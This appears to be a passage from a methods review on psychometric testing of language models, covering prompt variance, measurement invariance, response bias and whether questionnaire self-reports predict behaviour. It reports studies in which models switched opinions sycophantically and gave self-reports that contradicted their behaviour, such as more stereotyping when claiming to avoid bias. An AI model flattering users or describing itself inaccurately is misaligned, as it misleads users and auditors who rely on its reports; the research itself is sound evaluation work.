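The interaction can be large. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues made small changes to benchmark questions, such as typos or extra spaces, that preserved their meaning. A single such change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, which could not happen if every model's score shifted by the same amount. Because they ran each version only once, some of the reordering may be noise. The benchmarks measure ability, so the 63% figure does not carry over to personality.

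A variance component estimated from a few prompts is imprecise. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 25% with nine prompts and about 50% with three. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 LLMs rate mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with the students' learning gains. The choice of prompt accounted for a median of 2% of the variation in error, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%.

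Their study also found that combining several LLMs did not bring the ratings closer to the learning gains and often made them worse, because the LLMs shared the same errors. Similarly, if every wording of a questionnaire prompts flattering answers, averaging over 50 wordings will give a very precise score that is still just as flattering.

### Which prompts belong in the average

Averaging makes sense only for prompts that measure the same thing. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

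Messing's analysis of the knowledge benchmark MMLU shows why. Accuracy under four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt-related components made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so they wrote longer replies and many were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. He excluded the fifth prompt because it had changed the answer format.

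Researchers should test a personality questionnaire for invariance before averaging its scores across paraphrases. If one of nine paraphrases turns "I worry about things" into a statement about planning ahead, the average mixes neuroticism with conscientiousness, and adding more prompts does not fix this. But excluding a paraphrase only because its scores are unusual would make scores appear to vary less across prompts than they do.

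Publishing the results for each prompt variant lets readers check the average. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) averages each item over the available variants before its main analysis and releases the separate results with its code.

### Why answer formats need separate results

A researcher can treat nine paraphrases of an item as a sample of the many ways to word it. Ratings, lettered options and forced choice are not a sample of this kind, so an average score across them depends on which formats the researcher included. Messing recommends reporting the effect of such fixed choices alongside the main estimate.

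Averaging across formats can also hide a change in which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 3.8 with numbered options and 3.2 with lettered ones, while model B scores 3.4 and 3.6. Both average 3.5, although A scores higher with numbered options and B with lettered ones.

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Baihan Lin (2026) had eleven open models rate the depression symptoms of 189 people from interviews, using digits, letters or letters in reverse order. The model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, the model × format interaction for 15.8%, and stable differences between the people for 10.5%. Reversing the letters changed the share of people above the screening threshold by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85.

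Some formats were also worse at separating people who had screened positive on a questionnaire from people who had not. With digits, a randomly chosen person from the first group received a higher rating than one from the second in 78% of comparisons, compared with 71% with letters and 66% with reversed letters. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised the dependability of a person's score from 0.11 to only 0.53. Because these are ratings of patients, they don't show how large format effects are when a model describes itself, but they do show that models can react differently to the same format.

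Averaging the scores from the usual and reversed option orders is an exception, because it is meant to cancel a preference for the last option. The researcher should still publish the score from each order.

### What to report

The first three points below largely follow Zhicheng Lin's checklist for LLM research in psychology. The others cover the invariance tests and the averaging.

- The comparison that the study is meant to support, what counts as a respondent, and which respondents share a biography or model family.
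- The exact model version, the dates of the queries and the sampling settings, with the full prompts and raw answers.
- Any rules fixed in advance, including the fit limits and when to stop collecting data.
- Refusals for each item and condition, and how the scoring handled them.
- The number of forward- and reverse-keyed items, with the average raw answer to each kind in every condition.
- The fit of each model in the invariance sequence, the step that failed, the anchor items and the items with DIF.
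- The score before and after any adjustment.
- The number of prompts and runs, the variance components, and a standard error that includes the variation between prompts.
- Separate results for each answer format.

The constructed table below applies this to one model that answered ten extraversion items as 200 biographies. Each condition used a single prompt.

| Condition | Mean score | Response bias | Invariance with the baseline | Adjusted change, with standard error | Verdict |
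|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items, rated 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 0.20 | Baseline | – | The factor model fits, so the score can serve as a reference |
| Paraphrased items | 3.64 | 0.21 | Scalar step fails; two items have DIF | +0.04 (0.04) | No evidence of a change in extraversion |
| Job-interview sentence added | 3.85 | 0.19 | Scalar step holds | +0.45 (0.05) | A higher score on the same scale, for this sentence |
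| Statements in pairs | Not on this scale | – | Loadings proportional to the baseline | – | Report separately; do not compare averages |

The paraphrased items raised the raw score by 0.24, of which 0.20 came from the two items with DIF. The job-interview prompt raised the score by 0.45, or nine standard errors, but that standard error covers only the differences between biographies. If the increase varies across phrasings of the prompt with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error for job-interview prompts in general is about 0.30, and the 0.45 increase could be due to the phrasing. With nine phrasings and the same average increase, the standard error would be 0.11, and the result would apply to more than one phrasing.

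## What a passed or a failed test proves

The advice not to compare averages after a failed scalar step assumes that scores are comparable only if the items work the same way in both conditions. Some psychometricians reject this assumption. If they are right, a researcher may still be able to compare an LLM's average scores after a failed test.

### The dispute over whether comparisons need invariance

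Suppose a model answers ten extraversion items as each of 200 people described in biographies. Under a plain prompt, every item has the same loading and averages 4.0 after reverse scoring. When the prompt adds that the person is at a job interview, seven items average 4.3 and the three about talking to strangers average 4.9. The scale mean rises by 0.48 points. Because the loadings are equal, a change in the trait should have raised all ten items equally, so the test of scalar invariance fails.

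Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations in their position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. Meuleman and colleagues defend the same requirement for surveys across countries, so that comparisons reflect true differences rather than differences in measurement. They would not accept the 0.48 points as a change in extraversion. If the seven items are sound anchors, the trait accounts for 0.30 points and the three items about strangers add the other 0.18.

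The political scientist Christian Welzel and his co-authors disagree. In *Against the Mainstream*, a reply to Meuleman's group and other critics, they argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact that arises when groups with different means answer on a scale with fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of an item with mean m is at most (m − 1)(5 − m). For the three items about strangers, this limit drops from 3.00 to 0.39 as their mean rises from 4.0 to 4.9. Items with so little room to vary also covary less with the others, so their estimated loadings fall even if their relation to extraversion is unchanged.

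A ceiling effect can explain unequal loadings, but not why three items rose three times as much as the rest, since a ceiling would have limited their rise. An analyst who suspects a ceiling effect can switch to the factor model for ordered answers, which allows for the ends of the scale, before dismissing the failed test.

Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, also objected to judging a measure mainly by whether its items cohere. He gives more weight to "external linkages", meaning whether the score relates as expected to other things. In the job-interview case, a researcher could check whether personas with higher extraversion scores talk more in simulated conversations under both prompts. If they do, that would be a good reason to keep using the questionnaire. It would not show that extraversion rose by 0.48, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation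 unchanged.

Another argument against the requirement treats the questionnaire as fixed. Its ten items then have a well-defined average change even if they change by different amounts, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. Dropping the three items would also narrow what the score covers, since talking to strangers is arguably part of being extraverted at an interview. On this argument, the researcher reports the full 0.48 and adds the uncertainty from the choice of items. The ten item shifts have a standard deviation of 0.29, so this uncertainty is 0.29/√10 = 0.09 points, on top of the usual sampling error.

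The figures 0.30 and 0.48 measure different things, and which one to use depends on why the three items moved. If a paraphrase had accidentally changed their meaning, there would be no reason to count the extra rise as extraversion. When the prompt describes a new situation, the extra rise may be a real part of how the character behaves there.

Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every group comparison. In European Social Survey data on trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from country scores based on an approximately invariant factor model. This supports using simple averages to describe groups, at least for trust. A researcher who wants to do the same for job-interview prompts would first have to show that the two kinds of score also agree for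 LLMs.

None of these arguments helps much when the configural step fails, because the factor model then gives no evidence that the average measures extraversion at all.

### A faulty questionnaire or a missing trait

According to Sühr and Dorner's team, a lack of invariance between people and LLMs means either the test is flawed or personality works differently in LLMs, "if it exists at all". They also say that nobody can prove LLMs lack personality, and that researchers can only check whether the model behind the questionnaire explains LLM answers as well as human ones.

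A factor model assumes that the trait exists, that the respondents differ in it, that the items reflect it, and that nothing else makes the answers vary together. A failed test shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Further experiments can narrow down the possibilities.

| Possible reason for the failure | What to try next | Result that would support this reason |
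|---|---|---|
| The items do not suit LLMs | Rewrite them for LLMs | The expected factors appear |
| The respondents hardly differ in the trait | Add more varied models or personas | The expected factors appear with the same items |
| Response bias hides the trait | Balance the keying and model the bias | The expected factors appear after the correction |
| LLMs lack the trait | Try all of the above, and measure behaviour | Neither answers nor behaviour show the expected pattern |

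The last explanation gains support only as the others fail, so no single study can establish it.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tried new items and more models. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires were relevant to LLMs. The original items, written for humans, did not meet their standard, but items adapted for LLMs could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, several times as many models as in the other panels discussed so far.

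The five factors still did not appear. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so any two of them shared about 85% or more of their variance. This makes unsuitable items and a small sample less likely explanations for the missing structure.

Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. How reliably the scores can rank models depends on the source of the other 97%. If it were all independent noise, a researcher would have to average about 130 scores per model to reach a reliability of 0.80. If it came from prompts or items that affect each model differently, repeating the same questionnaire would not reduce it.

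Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. This may explain the merging, because if developers train some models more than others to make a good impression, those models will look more agreeable, more conscientious and calmer all at once. Plisiecki and colleagues likewise found one large component related to social desirability across 45 questionnaires.

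Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality in LLMs, and their results support this for the models they tested. But alignment training changes the scores, which shows that they reflect a real difference between models, even though the Big Five may be the wrong way to describe it.

### Definitions and descriptions

Part of the disagreement is about what "personality" means. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, the same four researchers (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. Sühr and Dorner's team note that psychologists define personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. They compare a personality test on an LLM to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display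 a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

The comparison is an argument against reading a neuroticism score as a sign of anxiety. It is a weaker argument against using the score only to summarise how a model answers. Using it this way doesn't require assuming that LLMs have feelings, just as a critic can call a newspaper aggressive without believing that it gets angry.

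In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) administered the BFI-2 to six LLMs at several temperatures, found significant differences on four of the five traits, and grouped the models by their profiles. They consider understanding such "personality-like behaviors" important for responsible development. Trait differences like these can be repeatable and still come from response bias, which was the main source of differences between models in the study by Meyer and colleagues.

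Sühr and Dorner's team similarly think a benchmark can rank models usefully without measuring intelligence, although rankings are stable across datasets only when the models have the same training data. They want researchers to develop new tests for the ways LLMs actually differ. They suggest that anxiety and trust may have no meaning for LLMs, while other traits have no human counterpart.

A profile can therefore be useful without being a human personality. But a company that picks a model for its high conscientiousness score presumably expects careful work, not just careful-sounding questionnaire answers. Whether it gets careful work depends on the model's behaviour, which even a perfectly invariant score may not predict.

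### What invariance leaves out

Meredith's definition of invariance covers only answers to the questionnaire, not behaviour outside it. A model could infer from its persona how extraverted the character is and answer every item accordingly, but chat in the same way whatever the persona says. Its answers could pass every step up to strict invariance even though its extraversion score would predict nothing about its conversations.

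Scalar invariance also doesn't guarantee that two personas with the same score have the same expected trait level. Scores contain noise, as rest scores do in DIF tests, so if the average trait level is higher under one prompt, a persona with that prompt probably has a higher level than a persona with the same score under the other prompt. Averaging scores over more runs shrinks this gap to the extent that the noise comes from sampling.

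### Self-reports and behaviour in 11 models

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-reports predict behaviour in four tasks. The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many cards to turn over in a game with rewards and penalties.
- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, sees someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again. The outcome is how often it switches.
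- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again.
- **Implicit bias:** it takes a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which looks for stereotyped associations in six areas.

The researchers compared the 44-item BFI with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour. This theory predicts a specific action from a person's intention to do it, which depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A typical BFI item asks whether the respondent is cautious in general, while an intention item asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game.

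For the main comparison, each model answered under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. With each combination, it was given two versions of the behaviour questionnaire, one for each of two opposite policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. This gave 54 observations per model and task. The correlations below describe how self-report and behaviour vary together within a model.

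| Task | Behaviour-specific self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the strongest correlations between a Big Five trait and behaviour were only 0.06 to 0.07 when both were measured in the same conversation, and none differed significantly from zero. Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a significant correlation, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Measuring trait and behaviour in separate conversations made no difference to the Big Five results.

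In people, a broad trait rarely correlates above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The low Big Five figures therefore differ less from those for people than a comparison with the 0.67 for honesty suggests.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the weak Big Five results, because the average alphas were 0.79 to 0.86, close to those in people. But these alphas come from runs with personas, while the correlations come from runs without them. Without personas, the average alpha ranged from 0.24 for extraversion to 0.72 for neuroticism. Their conclusion still holds, because they did not use extraversion to predict any of the tasks, and the other four traits had alphas of at least 0.61. Correcting a correlation of 0.07 for an alpha of 0.61 raises it only to 0.07/√0.61 = 0.09.

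The results for sycophancy show that a questionnaire can create the behaviour it seems to predict. After answering questions about independent judgement, several models almost never switched their opinion in the same conversation, but they switched 75% to 100% of the time in a separate one. The questionnaire had worked as an instruction that affected the models only while its text was in the conversation. Predicting behaviour in normal use therefore requires measuring that behaviour in a separate conversation.

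For implicit bias, the correlation persisted across separate conversations but was negative. Models showed more stereotyped associations in runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. A safety auditor who took these self-reports at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion. When the results from all four tasks were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

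Personas made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation between separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A developer who gives a chatbot a cautious persona may therefore get more cautious self-descriptions without more cautious behaviour.

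These correlations don't show whether a model with higher self-reported agreeableness than other models is also more sycophantic. Runs of one model that differ only in temperature, seed and system prompt may hardly vary in the trait, which limits any correlation within that model. Kocielnik and colleagues add in an appendix that differences between models in self-report do correlate with differences in behaviour, and they consider self-reports useful for choosing a model. With 11 models, however, a single correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant.

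### A questionnaire about chatbot behaviour

Contreras tested differences between models more directly, using the 100 items about chatbot behaviour, whose scales had alphas of at least 0.93. The factors also replicated well when Contreras analysed two halves of the runs separately, with a congruence between loadings of at least 0.957 for every factor. However, a strict confirmatory model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.53, so the scales are consistent and repeatable but have not passed even the configural step.

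To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. People rated 300 of the replies, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. Human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so observers could see differences between the models. Useless ratings alone therefore do not explain why self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average.

Guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, failed most clearly. People rated it more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-reports. The 95% interval ran from −0.49 to 0.16, which rules out a useful positive relation in this sample. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. For boldness and responsiveness, the intervals reached 0.47 and 0.46, so 25 models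 are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

Verbosity was the partial exception, but self-reported verbosity barely correlated with how many words a model wrote (0.12). The questionnaire may have measured the disclaimers and unrequested offers that make a reply feel long, although its correlations with counts of these were also modest (0.26 and 0.35).

Contreras also wrote multiple-choice scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour, but the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items (average correlation −0.07). Evidently, we can infer little about scores in one format from a high alpha in the other.

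The choice of judge also matters. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human judges' ratings. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04), without correction for multiple tests. If the difference is real, researchers who used only LLM judges could conclude that a questionnaire is valid because the same idea of a good assistant influences both the self-reports and the ratings.

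### Sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with questionnaires about attitudes. The researchers gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and treated each model as one individual. They left out factor analysis because they did not know what a proper sample of LLMs would be, so their study covers reliability and validity but not invariance.

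The models' answers were moderately reliable. Most models answered paraphrased items about as consistently as 150 people did, and usually gave the same answer when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. Reversing the answer options made answers much less consistent, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

Scores on different tests also correlated with each other as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.47). Safety training could produce this pattern even if the tests aren't valid, because a model that has learned to reject offensive statements will reject both sexist and racist ones.

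Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with what the models did in realistic tasks. The researchers looked for gender stereotypes in reference letters, checked whether housing recommendations differed between Black and white users, and asked the models for advice on moral dilemmas. The correlations with the test scores were weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but give more unequal housing recommendations.

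The study used only one task per attitude, and rejecting "Women are too easily offended" is not quite the opposite of calling a female candidate warm. Another task might have matched the questionnaire better. After one exclusion, this comparison had only 16 models, so a rank correlation had to reach about 0.50 to be significant. The results are stronger evidence against using these tests to certify a model as unbiased than they are that the scores are unrelated to all behaviour.

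### The further evidence a trait claim needs

Sühr and Dorner's team recommend testing what Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 called a nomological network, a set of predictions about how a trait relates to other traits and to behaviour. The predictions should be unlikely to come true if the claim is false. An average score close to the human one is therefore weak evidence, because human averages lie near the middle of the scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire also scores there.

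Agreement with a second personality questionnaire is also weak evidence, since the same response bias or social desirability can affect both. Behaviour is a better criterion, provided researchers choose it in advance, measure it in separate conversations and don't rely only on LLM judges. They should also check that the score predicts behaviour better than model size, response bias or social desirability does.

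One task is rarely enough to test a broad trait. If a trait score correlates at r with behaviour in each of n situations, and behaviour in any two situations correlates at c, its correlation with average behaviour is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, averaging over 20 situations raises a correlation of 0.20 per situation to 0.53, but it raises a correlation of 0.07, like the best Big Five results for the 11 models, to only 0.18. Averaging gives the Big Five a fairer test, but it can't make a score predict behaviour well if the two are almost unrelated in each situation.

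Researchers can also alter an LLM's training to test what its scores measure, which psychologists cannot do with people. They could fine-tune copies of one model to give in to users to different degrees, using conversations in which the assistant never describes itself. If the agreeableness score measures a trait that also guides behaviour, the copies trained to give in more often should show more agreeableness in both self-reports and new kinds of conversation, while their openness should stay about the same. If only the behaviour changes, the questionnaire has failed to detect a difference that the researchers created. If all five scores move in the flattering direction, the training has probably changed how the model presents itself. The researchers should repeat the invariance test on the copies, because fine-tuning can also change how a model interprets the items.
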